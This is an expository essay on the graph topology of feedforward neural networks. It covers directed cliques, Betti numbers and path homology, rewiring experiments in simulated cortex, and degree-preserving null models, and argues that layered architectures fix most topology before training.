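# Why topology-destroying rewiring of trained feedforward networks is hard to interpret

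## Rewiring experiments and the graph terms they use

A rewiring experiment tests whether the pattern of connections in a network affects what the network does. The experimenter rearranges the connections of a working network to remove some structural feature, while preserving simpler properties such as the number of connections, and compares the network's behaviour before and after. If the behaviour changes, the experimenter attributes the change to the missing feature. Neuroscientists have run such experiments on simulated brain tissue. In principle, the design carries over easily to artificial neural networks, where a researcher can read and edit every connection.

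The simplest artificial networks are feedforward. Numbers enter at one side, pass through units that each do a small calculation, and leave at the other side without passing through any unit twice. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a picture.

A rewiring experiment compares an original network G with a rewired network G′. Suppose that G and G′ agree on a list of simple statistics, differ in the feature of interest, and behave differently. We can conclude that the feature caused the difference in behaviour only if G and G′ differ in nothing else that affects behaviour. Meeting this condition is the main difficulty, because moving a connection nearly always changes several things at once.

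Pokorny, Awile and colleagues (2025), in *A connectome manipulation framework for the systematic and reproducible study of structure–function relationships*, explain why researchers should manipulate wiring as well as observe it. A detailed wiring map of brain tissue contains many non-random patterns. Recordings from the same tissue can show which patterns accompany which activity, but only manipulating a pattern can show that it is a cause and not a by-product. They add that changing a complex pattern while leaving the rest of the wiring alone can be conceptually or mathematically hard.

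A single rewired network might be unrepresentative, so researchers usually generate many. They call the collection a null model. Its networks share chosen properties with the original and are otherwise random. Null models have two uses that are easy to confuse. One is to compare structure, by testing whether the original contains more of some feature than the shared properties would produce by chance. Even a large difference doesn't show whether the feature affects the network's behaviour. The other is to run the randomised networks and compare their behaviour with the original's.

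### From a network to a graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes together with a set of edges, each of which points from one node to another. To turn a feedforward network into a directed graph, make every unit a node, counting inputs and outputs, and draw an edge from unit i to unit j wherever the output of i enters the calculation at j. A typical unit j computes

f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ),

where xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, bⱼ is a constant and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The weight wᵢⱼ becomes a label on the edge i→j, and the result is a weighted directed graph. The constants and the function f belong to the nodes and drop out of the picture.

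A node layer is a set of units at one depth of the network, and L is the number of node layers, including inputs and outputs. In a strictly layered network, connections run only from one node layer to the next. For example, a network with an input a, two middle units b and c, an output d, and edges a→b, a→c, b→d and c→d is strictly layered, with L = 3. Adding an edge a→d would create a skip connection, since that edge jumps over a node layer.

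Rewiring such a graph can mean changing which units the edges join. It can also mean keeping every edge in place and changing the weight placement, which is the assignment of weights to edges. Neither kind of rewiring adds or removes edges.

Lower-order statistics are properties of single units or single connections. In the four-unit network above, they include the edge count (four), the out-degree of a (two outgoing edges), the in-degree of d (two incoming edges), the set of weight values, and the total weight at each unit. Higher-order structure consists of patterns that involve three or more units, such as the two separate routes from a to d.

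### Cliques, holes and swaps

A directed clique, or directed simplex, is a set of units that can be ordered so that each one connects to every later one. Three units with edges a→b, a→c and b→c form one, but a ring, a→b→c→a, does not, because no ordering makes every edge point forward. The dimension of a directed clique is its number of units minus one, so a connected pair has dimension 1 and a directed clique of three units has dimension 2. Reimann, Nolte and colleagues (2017), in *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link between Structure and Function*, work out how selective the definition is for four units that are all joined to one another. If no pair connects in both directions, there are 64 ways to orient the six edges, of which 24 give a directed clique and 40 contain a cycle.

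The directed flag complex of a graph is the geometric object made by filling in every directed clique. *Computing persistent homology of directed flag complexes* (Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues, 2019) defines its k-dimensional pieces as the ordered lists of nodes (v₀, v₁, …, vₖ) with an edge from vᵢ to vⱼ whenever i < j. A node becomes a point, an edge a line segment, a directed clique of three nodes a filled triangle, and a directed clique of four a solid tetrahedron. Pieces that share nodes join along their common face. The clique a→b, a→c, b→c therefore becomes a filled triangle, but the ring a→b→c→a is not a directed clique, so it stays an empty outline.

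Betti numbers count the holes in this object, dimension by dimension. The zeroth, β₀, is the number of connected pieces. The first, β₁, is the number of independent loops that no triangles fill, and β₂ counts hollow cavities, such as the inside of an octahedron made of eight triangles. The formal definition uses the boundary map ∂ₙ, which sends each n-dimensional piece to the sum of its faces:

βₙ = nullity(∂ₙ) − rank(∂ₙ₊₁), for n ≥ 1.

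For n = 1, the nullity is the number of independent closed loops, and the rank is the number of those loops that are filled by triangles. The network a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d has one closed loop and no triangles, so β₁ = 1. Adding the skip connection a→d creates a second independent loop, but it also creates two directed cliques, (a, b, d) and (a, c, d), which fill both loops, so β₁ falls to 0.

The double-edge swap is the standard tool for changing such features while holding simpler ones fixed. It replaces edges a→b and c→d with a→d and c→b, so each of the four units keeps its in-degree and out-degree. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) traces the idea to Petersen in 1891 and mentions several later rediscoveries. A swap is valid only if it creates no self-loop or duplicate edge, a rule that *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) sets out for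 undirected graphs.

A graph with the edges a→b, a→c, b→c and c→d contains one directed clique of three, (a, b, c), and has β₁ = 0. Swapping the targets of a→b and c→d gives a→d and c→b, and leaves a→c and b→c unchanged. All degrees stay the same, but the clique disappears and β₁ rises to 1, because b→c and c→b now form an unfilled loop. The swap also creates a pair of units connected in both directions, which the original graph did not have, so removing the clique is not its only effect.

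Many successive swaps produce a sample from a degree-preserving null model. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* points out, for the central structure it studies, that high-degree nodes alone can't explain why a network stands out from such a null model, because the randomised networks contain them too. In directed graphs, double swaps alone may not reach every graph with the given degrees, as *Efficiently sampling the realizations of irregular, but linearly bounded bipartite and directed degree sequences* (2017) discusses. For example, the ring a→b→c→a and its reverse have identical degrees, but every double swap within the ring produces a self-loop, so the sampler also needs triple swaps.

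### The template from simulated cortex

The template for experiments using these ideas comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to digitally reconstruct and simulate pieces of rodent cortex. Reimann and colleagues analysed 42 variants of a reconstructed microcircuit of rat neocortex, each with about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. They found directed simplices of dimension up to 6 or 7, and as many as 80 million of dimension 3.

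They compared these counts with three null models. One was a random graph with the same number of neurons and the same density of connections. Another connected neurons at a random selection of the places where one neuron's axon (its output fibre) passes within a micrometre of another's dendrites (the branches that receive input). The most realistic shuffled connections only within the same pair of cell types and the same distance band. All three had far fewer directed simplices above dimension 1, and the difference grew with dimension.

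In 2017 most of the Betti numbers were impractical to compute. Lütgehetmann and colleagues later wrote faster software and used it to approximate them for one cortical column and for a random graph of the same size and density.

| Graph | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | β₄ | β₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed cortical column | 1 | 15,438 | 14,992,658 | 4,951,674 | 9,821 | 37 |
| Random graph | 1 | 19,984 | 7,857,917 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

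The random graph has more one-dimensional loops than the cortical column, but the column stands out for its holes of dimension 2 and above. The random graph has almost no holes from dimension 3 upward. Large cliques also appear in real tissue, so they are not an artefact of the reconstruction method. In *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) found directed simplices up to dimension 7 in an electron-microscope map of mouse visual cortex. There were many more of them than in controls that preserved only how connections depend on distance.

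The 2017 paper also offers correlational evidence about function. In simulations, the firing of two connected neurons was more strongly correlated when they belonged to higher-dimensional simplices. The correlation was strongest for the last two neurons of a simplex, which share the most input. The paper used the null models only to compare structure, so the experiment did not show how removing the cliques affects activity.

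Nolte, Gal and colleagues (2020) took that step in *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. In the original circuit, whether one neuron connects to another depends on the individual shapes of their branches. For the control circuit, they replaced these shapes with an average axon cloud and an average dendrite cloud for each of 55 cell types, and used the cells' positions to calculate how much the clouds of any two neurons would overlap. They then drew connections at random, with probability proportional to the square of the overlap, until each pair of cell types had as many connections as in the original circuit.

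They reused the existing synapses for the new wiring. Each synapse kept its position on the dendrite, its strength and its dynamics, but its input neuron was replaced with another of the same type. They rewired only excitatory connections, because too many of the new inhibitory connections had no existing synapse to use. Among excitatory connections, 0.12 per cent were lost for this reason.

The rewiring that produced the control circuit also removed a small fraction of connections and scrambled the delays with which signals arrive. Nolte and colleagues therefore built a third circuit that kept the original wiring, but with 0.12 per cent of excitatory connections removed at random and the delays shuffled. Any change that appears in the control circuit but not in the third must come from something other than these side effects.

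The control circuit kept the original's neurons, with the same positions and electrical properties, and almost the same number of connections between each pair of cell types. It approximately preserved the dependence of connections on distance and the surplus of two-way connections. The number of 2-simplices fell from around 80 million to just over 60 million. (Reimann and colleagues give the figure of 80 million for 3-simplices, and Lütgehetmann and colleagues give about 70 million for "2- and 3-simplices", so a figure may be mislabelled somewhere, but the order of magnitude is not in dispute.) An earlier control that kept only distance dependence had cut the count to 40 million, so the new one was a much milder intervention.

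The effects on activity were modest. The spontaneous firing rate of excitatory neurons barely changed, though the control circuit began firing in synchronised bursts at a lower calcium concentration. Its population response to repeated identical sensory input also varied more from trial to trial. The clearest change was in the correlations inside simplices. In the original circuit, these were highest at the receiving end of a simplex and lowest at the sending end. In the control circuit this gradient weakened, and in the largest simplices it vanished. The third circuit kept the gradient, so the lost connections and scrambled delays do not explain the change.

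The experiment does not rule out degree as an explanation. Averaging the shapes of neurons also evened out how many connections each one has. The standard deviation fell from 152 to 110 for out-degree and from 176 to 158 for in-degree, and the most heavily connected hub neurons disappeared. The firing rates of individual neurons then rose or fell with their in-degree. Nolte and colleagues count only average degrees as first-order structure, but by the definition given above, a single unit's degree is also a lower-order statistic, and the experiment changed it along with the cliques. They concede that the separation is less clean than they had hoped, and say that a control that fixed every neuron's degree would no longer strictly preserve the number of connections between cell types.

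In *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, Egas Santander, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared four wiring maps (worm, fly larva, mouse and the Blue Brain model) with degree-preserving controls. All four maps had more directed simplices than their controls, so degrees alone do not account for the cliques. The researchers also rewired the Blue Brain model. Simplifying its wiring made neurons respond less consistently to a repeated stimulus, and enriching it made them respond more consistently, while firing rates stayed stable.

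However, mean reliability rose by less than 1 per cent, even for an extreme increase in simplex counts. The effect also depended strongly on the share of connections they had rewired, so some of it may come from the amount of rewiring rather than the structure. To check this for one family of changes, the addition of two-way connections within simplices, they added the same number of connections at random, and the effect on reliability was substantially different.

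Despite these complications, the cortical experiments are easier to interpret in one respect, because the simulated circuit has not learned to respond to particular stimuli or carry out particular computations. Nolte and colleagues list this as a caveat. The circuit's synaptic strengths came from the statistics of cell types, not from a process that fitted them to one another for a task, so a synapse that receives input from a different neuron of the same type is about as plausible as it was before. Rewiring therefore can't disrupt a learned ability, and the control circuit is just another circuit whose activity can be compared with the original's.

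Rewiring does affect these circuits. When Pokorny and colleagues simplified the wiring of a newer cortical model, they had to readjust the background input over several rounds before firing rates matched biological values again. But that adjustment restored a general level of activity, which is a much less specific target than a learned mapping from inputs to outputs.

Rewiring a trained feedforward network may not show whether its topology matters. The layered architecture settles most of the topology before training begins, so there may be little for rewiring to destroy. Training also fits each weight to its place among the others, so moving the weights can damage the learned function whether or not the topology matters.

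## What a layered architecture fixes before training

In a strictly layered network, a unit's depth is the number of its node layer, counted from 1 (the inputs) to L (the outputs). Every edge leads from one depth to the next. This rule alone excludes directed cycles and large directed cliques, regardless of the network's weights or sparsity.

A layered network has no directed cycles, because every edge leads to a deeper layer and a path along the edges can never return to the unit where it began. The same is true of feedforward networks with skip connections, since their edges also lead to deeper layers.

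A directed clique of three units has the edges a→b, b→c and a→c. In a strictly layered network, each edge goes from one node layer to the next, so a→b and b→c place c two layers after a. The edge a→c would then have to be a skip connection, which a strictly layered network doesn't have. Every larger directed clique contains a clique of three, so the largest directed clique in a strictly layered network is a connected pair.

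Nolte and colleagues could remove directed cliques of three neurons from simulated cortex, but a strictly layered network has none. The only holes left to study are loops, and the architecture also determines most of those.

### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every unit connects to every unit of the next node layer. Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues (2019), in *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*, worked out the Betti numbers of such networks exactly. For the directed flag complex, they proved that β₀ = 1, that there are no holes of dimension 2 or above, and that

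β₁ = 1 − V + E,

where V is the number of units and E the number of edges. The reasoning is short. Without cliques of three, the complex has no filled triangles, so it is just the graph itself, drawn as points and lines. Joining V units into one piece takes V − 1 edges and creates no loop. Each of the remaining edges closes one new independent loop, and nothing fills it.

For example, a network with three inputs, four middle units and two outputs (a 3-4-2 network) has V = 9 and E = 3×4 + 4×2 = 20, so β₁ = 1 − 9 + 20 = 12.

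The flag complex is of so little use here because it builds its higher-dimensional pieces from cliques. Path homology builds them from directed paths. A path of degree p is a sequence of p + 1 units with an edge from each unit to the next, and its boundary is the alternating sum of the sequences that remain after deleting one unit at a time. Deleting a unit from the middle of a path can leave consecutive units with no edge between them, so path homology allows only combinations of paths in which these broken sequences cancel. For example, the paths a→b→d and a→c→d both leave the broken sequence (a, d), which cancels when we subtract one path from the other. The difference then acts as a filled square. The four-unit network with these edges has β₁ = 1 in the flag complex but no holes in path homology.

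Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the path homology of a fully connected network with widths n₁, …, n_L is non-zero only in degree L − 1, where its rank is

(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)…(n_L − 1).

This is the reduced version of the theory, which lowers the zeroth Betti number by one. The proof adds one node layer at a time. A closed combination of full-length paths assigns to each unit in the last node layer a combination of paths through the earlier layers. For the boundary to vanish, each shorter combination must be closed, and together they must sum to zero. We can choose the closed combinations freely for all but one unit in the last node layer, and the zero sum determines the remaining one. Each new node layer of width n therefore multiplies the rank by n − 1. In lower degrees every closed combination is a boundary, because the layers are fully connected and we can always extend its paths by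 another unit.

For the 3-4-2 network, the rank is 2×3×1 = 6, in degree 2. If any node layer has only one unit, the rank is zero, however large the other node layers are.

Both results depend only on the widths, as must any other property of the unweighted graph, because the widths determine the whole graph. Training changes the weights but not the graph, so a 3-4-2 network has 12 loops before and after training, even if it is trained on the wrong labels.

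### Sparse networks

Many networks have only some of the possible connections between adjacent layers, often because a researcher has pruned the rest. A mask records which connections exist, with a 1 for each one that is present and a 0 for each one that is missing. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) treats the mask between two adjacent layers as its own graph.

The argument about loops carries over. A sparse layered network still has no triangles, but it may fall into several pieces, so the formula becomes

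β₁ = β₀ − V + E.

Rewiring keeps V and E fixed, so it can change β₁ only by splitting the network or joining pieces together. Each additional piece adds exactly one loop.

For example, suppose a network has four inputs, a₁ to a₄, and four outputs, b₁ to b₄, with eight edges that form a single ring if we ignore their direction: a₁→b₁, a₂→b₁, a₂→b₂, a₃→b₂, a₃→b₃, a₄→b₃, a₄→b₄ and a₁→b₄. This network has one connected piece (β₀ = 1) and one loop (β₁ = 1). A double-edge swap that replaces a₃→b₂ and a₁→b₄ with a₃→b₄ and a₁→b₂ cuts the ring into two separate loops of four edges each, so β₀ and β₁ both rise to 2.

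In practice, masks seldom come close to breaking a network into pieces. Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, measured the share of edges that lie on a complete path from input to output in randomly masked networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 units. With one standard way of spreading connections over the layers, nearly all edges lay on such a path until about 99.6 to 99.7 per cent of the possible connections were missing, and then the share dropped sharply. This indicates only roughly when a random mask starts to break up, because it doesn't count the separate pieces. Most pruning methods stop far short of that point. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* gives 10 per cent of weights as a typical share to keep.

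Beyond the threshold, broken connectivity is associated with worse performance. With 99.9 per cent of edges missing, a standard method that prunes and regrows edges during training left only 48 per cent of the remaining edges on complete paths. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification task with 100 classes, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 21 per cent of the time. A modified method that favoured complete paths kept over 98 per cent of edges on them and raised the score to 35 per cent. But we hardly need topology to explain this, since an edge on no complete path can't carry information from input to output.

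For most layered networks, then, rewiring can hardly destroy the topology of the flag complex. Manin and Marcolli (2020) similarly call the feedforward case "essentially trivial" in *Homotopy Theoretic and Categorical Models of Neural Information Networks*. Their theory links a network's capacity to represent stimuli to the topology of its cliques, partly because of the cortical findings of Reimann and colleagues.

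### What rewiring can still change

β₁ leaves out much of a network's higher-order structure. For example, it counts a loop of four edges and a loop of eight edges alike. In a strictly layered network, a four-edge loop can take only two shapes. Either two units both connect to the same two units in the next node layer, or one unit reaches another by two routes, as in a→b→d and a→c→d. Rewiring a sparse mask can change the number of loops of each shape.

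These shapes can mislead, however, because the architecture creates many of them before training. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) trained a small network with layer widths of 31, 20, 10 and 4 on two artificial classification tasks, then searched it for motifs, which are small patterns that occur more often than in randomised networks. Two four-unit motifs stood out under all three schemes for setting the initial weights. One was the two-route pattern, which they call a diamond. Under two of those schemes, both were already the most prominent motifs before training, and the researchers concede that the layered design may be responsible. If the randomised networks preserve degrees but not layers, diamonds could stand out merely because the original network is layered.

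The number of paths from input to output can also vary. The degrees fix this number in a network with three node layers, because each middle unit contributes its in-degree times its out-degree, but they don't fix it in a network with four. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are in the second of four layers and receive three edges and one, while v₁ and v₂ are in the third and send three and one. The connections u₁→v₁ and u₂→v₂ give 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 paths, but swapping their targets gives 3×1 + 1×3 = 6.

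Path counts may affect how a network functions. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) analyses networks pruned before training, in the limit of infinite width. Random pruning spreads paths evenly, whereas pruning methods that use the data concentrate paths on informative inputs, which the analysis links to better generalisation.

Modularity, the tendency of connections to fall within groups of units instead of between them, can also change. Two dense groups joined by a single edge have the same β₁ as an evenly mixed network with the same numbers of units and edges.

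A single swap can also change path homology without changing any unit's degree, the edge count, the number of pieces or β₁. If we add two units, d₁ and d₂, to the ring of eight edges, and each receives a connection from all four b units, the network is in one piece both before and after the swap, and β₁ = 1 − 10 + 16 = 7 in both cases. But the path homology in degree 2 has rank 1 before the swap and rank 2 after it. *Recursive Computation of Path Homology for Stratified Digraphs* (Zhu and Chi, 2026) shows that adding a fully connected node layer of width n multiplies the top rank by n − 1. Here n − 1 = 1, so the top rank equals the number of loops between the a and b units.

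An experimenter who wants to destroy a topological feature in a sparse layered network could therefore choose this one, with some reservations. One reservation is computing time. Zhu and Chi's algorithm works layer by layer and is much faster than the general method. For 200 random subgraphs of a 4-10-10-10 network, each with 90 per cent of the edges, it took about two seconds, while the general method took over three hours. But its running time grows with the cube of the ranks that arise during the computation. For a fully connected network whose first three node layers have 784, 128 and 128 units, the rank at those layers already exceeds 12 million.

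A very sparse mask can also easily have rank zero, which leaves nothing to measure. A unit beyond the input layer with at most one incoming edge can't be part of a full-depth cycle, and neither can a unit before the output layer with at most one outgoing edge. Deleting such units may leave others with too few edges. The rank can also jump after a small change. In a fully connected network with a single output and two units in the node layer before it, adding a second output raises the rank from zero to the product of (width − 1) over all the earlier node layers, which can be arbitrarily large. Zhu and Chi saw no such jumps when they removed edges at random, but they leave open whether the rank is usually stable.

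Huntsman (2026), in *Magnitude homology and Euler characteristics of directed acyclic graphs*, uses a statistic that takes less computation, an alternating sum of Betti numbers for the routes between one input and one output. In random layered graphs with six units in each of three middle layers and ten edges between adjacent ones, the statistic still takes many values, and it rises as the routes become more parallel. Huntsman also applied it to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, choosing the same number of units and edges per layer each time. Plotting the statistic for every input pixel produced recognisable digits.

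An earlier version of the analysis did not fix the numbers of units and edges. Its results correlated very strongly with the networks' pattern of correct and mistaken classifications, but only because the graphs grew with the amount of data. The later version removes this artefact by fixing both numbers, but it doesn't fix degrees. It also chooses units and edges partly by how active they are, so the results for the digits may reflect activity as much as topology.

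Finally, moving the weights among existing edges changes none of the quantities above, but it does change any graph that depends on the size of the weights. Chowdhury and colleagues trained 4-10-3 networks to classify iris flowers and then removed edges, weakest first. The rank of the path homology in degree 2 started at 3×9×2 = 54, as their theorem requires, and fell gradually. This decline is not evidence of learning, because Zhu and Chi show that the rank in the top degree can never rise as edges are removed, and they found a similarly gradual fall with random weights.

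### Skip connections

Adding skip connections raises the limit on clique size. If every unit connects to every unit in all later node layers, a directed clique can contain at most one unit from each node layer, and the largest has L units. In the 3-4-2 network, each choice of an input, a middle unit and an output then forms a directed clique, so there are 3×4×2 = 24 triangles.

| 3-4-2 network | Edges | Directed cliques of three | β₁ | β₂ |
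|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly layered | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Every pair of node layers linked | 26 | 24 | 0 | 6 |

The triangles fill every loop and enclose six cavities. The strictly layered version also has path-homology rank six, and the two numbers match in general. When every pair of the L node layers is linked, the flag complex has holes only in dimension L − 1, and their number is the product of (width − 1) over the layers.

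The length of the skip connections limits the size of directed cliques. The first and last units of a directed clique are joined directly, so if no edge spans more than s steps of depth, no clique has more than s + 1 units. A skip connection can join the first and last units of a clique of three or more only if some unit between them connects to both.

This last condition matters for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. In a graph of individual units, this addition is an edge of fixed weight 1 from each input unit of the block to the matching output unit. If the block has one hidden layer, each hidden unit forms a directed clique of three with each such pair. If it has two hidden layers, no hidden unit connects to both an input unit and an output unit, so the block contains no triangle despite its skip connections.

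Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have a very different graph if we take larger parts as nodes. Each transformer block has two sub-layers, one for attention and one feedforward. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the standard design, in which each sub-layer receives the sum of the initial embedding (the numerical form of the input) and the outputs of all earlier sub-layers. If the embedding and the sub-layers are the nodes, every pair is linked, so a transformer with 12 blocks is a single directed clique of 25 nodes. This is the largest clique possible with that many nodes, but it is solid, with no holes. Here too, the architecture fixes the topology before training.

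We could dispute whether these links are separate connections. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the output of layer 3 is still present in the sum when the signal reaches layer 30, but that layer 30 has no way to pick it out. Some recent models make the links explicit. In Attention Residuals, a design described in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer receives a weighted average of all earlier outputs and learns how to set the weights. A variant that uses fewer resources groups the layers and passes on one sum per group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes such a design with four transformer blocks per group. In these models the links between distant layers have weights that an experimenter could rearrange, although the set of possible links is still fixed.

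The choice of nodes can thus determine the result. A strictly layered network is a chain with no loops when the nodes are whole layers, but a 3-4-2 network has 12 loops when the nodes are units. In a transformer, the nodes could also be individual attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention sub-layer). Heads in the same sub-layer don't feed one another, so a clique can contain at most one head from each sub-layer, but the embedding feeds every head, so it fills every hole.

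The topology depends even on how the constants bⱼ are represented. Some diagrams show them as weights from an extra unit that always outputs 1. In the 3-4-2 network, this unit would connect to all six non-input units, create eight directed cliques of three and reduce β₁ from 12 to 9, without changing the function the network computes.

### Moving edges between layers

Rewiring can accidentally introduce skip connections because the standard double-edge swap ignores layers. In the fully connected 3-4-2 network, a swap can take an edge a→b from the inputs to the middle and an edge c→d from the middle to the outputs, where b and c are different units, and replace them with a→d and c→b. The edge a→d is a skip connection, and c→b joins two units in the same node layer. The network now has five directed cliques of three, and it is deeper because b depends on the output of c. In a network with more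 node layers, a swap can also create an edge that points backwards and closes a cycle.

Such a null model would have more directed cliques than the original network, whereas the cortical null models had fewer. The swaps would add the cliques that the experiment was supposed to remove, and any loss of function could come from changing the architecture.

Edges can also move from one weight layer to another without breaking the layered pattern, for instance when a sparse network loses a connection near the input and gains one near the output. The total edge count stays the same, and so does β₁ if the number of connected components is unchanged, but one layer now has fewer weights and another has more. This also changes the architecture, so a rewiring meant to preserve it must keep each edge between the same two node layers.

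## Ways to randomise a layered network and what each one preserves

A null model for a layered network has to keep the layers. Otherwise the comparison only rediscovers the architecture.

Directed cycles show the problem most clearly. Suppose we give every edge in the fully connected 3-4-2 network a random direction. If we ignore direction, the network contains 60 four-edge loops. Each loop has 16 possible orientations, two of which are directed cycles, so the randomised networks contain 7.5 directed four-edge cycles on average. The original contains none because its designers chose a feedforward architecture, so the difference is not a discovery about the trained network.

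Similar shortages appear in natural networks. Domínguez-García, Pigolotti and Muñoz (2015), in *Inherent directionality explains the lack of feedback loops in empirical networks*, counted loops in food webs, gene-regulation networks, neural wiring and social networks. They compared each network with two kinds of randomised version. One randomised only the directions of the links, and the other also rewired the links while preserving every node's in-degree and out-degree. In all the biological and ecological networks, directed cycles made up a much smaller fraction of loops than in either randomised version.

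They explain the shortage by an underlying order, such as the order from prey to predator, which each link follows with probability γ. Fitting γ alone reproduced the observed fractions well for most networks. For the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, γ was above 0.999, and for a feedforward network it is 1. Bianconi, Gulbahce and Motter (2007), in *Local structure of directed networks*, found similar shortages but stressed correlations between the degrees of connected nodes, so the explanation for natural networks is open to argument. In an artificial feedforward network, the order explains the shortage because the designer imposed it.

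### Acyclic null models

Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, argue that the order of the nodes defines most such networks and that the lack of cycles follows from it. Their main null model therefore starts from an ordered list of nodes, each with a given in-degree and out-degree, and joins them at random without violating the order.

They wrote the model for citation networks, whose edges point back in time, but reversing the arrows gives a feedforward version. Give each unit as many loose outgoing ends as its out-degree and as many loose incoming ends as its in-degree. Then visit the units in order, and attach each incoming end to an unused outgoing end of an earlier unit, chosen at random. This works only if enough outgoing ends are available at every step, which means that

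λᵢ = (sum of out-degrees before unit i) − (sum of in-degrees up to and including unit i)

must never be negative, and must be zero for the first and last units. λᵢ is the number of edges that pass unit i without touching it. A unit with in-degree kᵢ can attach its incoming ends in (λᵢ + kᵢ)!/λᵢ! ways. This number depends only on the degrees, so every permitted matching of the ends is equally likely. The running time is proportional to the number of edges.

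A variant of the model fixes only the expected degrees. It draws the number of edges between each pair of nodes independently, which simplifies calculations but lets the actual degrees vary.

In a companion paper, *Random acyclic networks* (2009), Karrer and Newman tested the model on citations among 27,221 physics papers. The probability that one paper cites another depended on their positions in time much as the model predicts. In an ordinary directed random graph, which allows cycles, this probability depends on time only through the papers' degrees, a prediction they call entirely incompatible with the data.

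The acyclic model can also reveal structure that order and degrees do not explain. In a network of 26,084 US Supreme Court decisions, Karrer and Newman found a correlation of 0.184 between the in-degrees of citing and cited decisions, but the model predicts only 0.022. Frequently cited decisions thus tend to cite one another more than expected from their dates and citation counts.

For a strictly layered network, however, the model preserves too little, because it lets an edge start at any earlier unit. If we apply it to the 3-4-2 network, on average about three of the 20 edges run straight from an input to an output, and about three more connect middle units to each other. The model also allows several edges between the same two units. These repeated edges are negligible in a large sparse network but common in a small dense one.

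Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, compared four ways to randomise an acyclic network by swapping its existing edges:

| Method | Degrees preserved | Sizes of the connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| a | Total degree of each node | Preserved |
| b | Total degree of each node | Not preserved |
| c | In-degree and out-degree of each node | Preserved |
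| d | In-degree and out-degree of each node | Not preserved |

Methods a and b swap edges without regard to their direction, then number the nodes at random and point every edge the same way along the numbering. Methods c and d number the nodes to agree with the original directions and reject any swap that would create an edge against the numbering. To preserve the connected pieces, methods a and c swap two edges only if a third edge already links them.

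Goñi and colleagues applied each method to three real networks and measured the joint entropy of the degrees at the two ends of an edge, which is lower when the degrees are more closely related. For each method, they generated 500 randomised networks and computed a z-score, which is the original network's joint entropy minus the average for the randomised networks, divided by their standard deviation.

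The choice of method changed the conclusions. In the family tree of cells in the worm *C. elegans*, for example, the entropy linking in-degree to out-degree was 0.99 in the original and 3.71 under methods a and b, a difference of more than 200 standard deviations. Under methods c and d it stayed at 0.99, with no significant difference from the original. Nearly every cell has exactly one parent, so preserving in-degrees forces the randomised network to be a tree too, which leaves little to randomise.

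In a network of PhD supervisors and their students, even the sign of the z-score depended on the randomisation method. The entropy linking the out-degrees at the two ends of an edge was 6.34 in the original network. Networks randomised with method a averaged 5.56 (z = +6.7), so the original looked less ordered than chance. Those randomised with method c averaged 6.39 (z = −4.5), so the original looked more ordered than chance.

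None of the four methods keeps a network strictly layered. Methods a and b can turn an input into an output. Methods c and d keep every unit's in-degree and out-degree, but the numbering allows edges that jump over a layer or join two units in the same layer. Any swap that method c makes in a strictly layered network creates a skip connection. The method swaps edges that a third edge links, so it replaces one edge of a path i→k→j with the direct edge i→j, which jumps over k's layer.

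### Swapping edges between two node layers

The remedy is to randomise the connections between each pair of adjacent node layers separately. Write the mask as a table with a row for each sending unit and a column for each receiving unit. The row sums are then the out-degrees and the column sums are the in-degrees that these connections contribute. One step of the algorithm is as follows:

1. Choose two existing connections at random, a→b and c→d, from this mask.
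2. If a = c or b = d, or if a→d or c→b already exists, reject the swap and leave the mask unchanged.
3. Otherwise, replace the two connections with a→d and c→b.
4. Count the step as completed in either case.

A double swap moves ones at (a, b) and (c, d) in the mask to (a, d) and (c, b), which must have held zeros. It can't create self-loops, because no unit belongs to both node layers. Double swaps are enough to reach every mask with the same row and column sums. *Spectral Gap for the Binary Fixed-Margin Swap Chain* (Fu, Qin and Wang, 2026) traces this result to Ryser in 1957. Double swaps are not always enough for directed graphs in general, but researchers often use them alone anyway, according to *Uniform sampling of undirected and directed graphs with a fixed degree sequence* (2009).

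According to *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, incorrect algorithms tend to overlook the rule that rejected swaps count as steps. For example, exactly five masks have row sums 2, 1, 1 and column sums 2, 1, 1. One permits four valid swaps, and each of the others permits three. A sampler that doesn't count rejected swaps will visit the mask with four valid swaps 25 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, because more swaps lead to it. If rejections count, the sampler stays longer at masks with fewer valid swaps, and all five become equally likely.

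The number of steps needed is harder to determine. *Mixing Times of Switch Chains via High-Dimensional Expansion* (Robertson, 2026) gives a heuristic estimate of roughly m log m steps for a graph with m edges, since each swap moves two edges and every edge needs a chance to move. Robertson also proved a bound of order Δ²m log m for undirected graphs with maximum degree Δ, provided that m is at least a constant times Δ⁸. The proof does not cover masks, whose edges must run between two sets of units, and the condition on m is hard to meet. A mask between two layers of 128 units that keeps 10 per cent of the connections has about 1,640 edges and an average degree of about 13, and 13⁸ is over 800 million.

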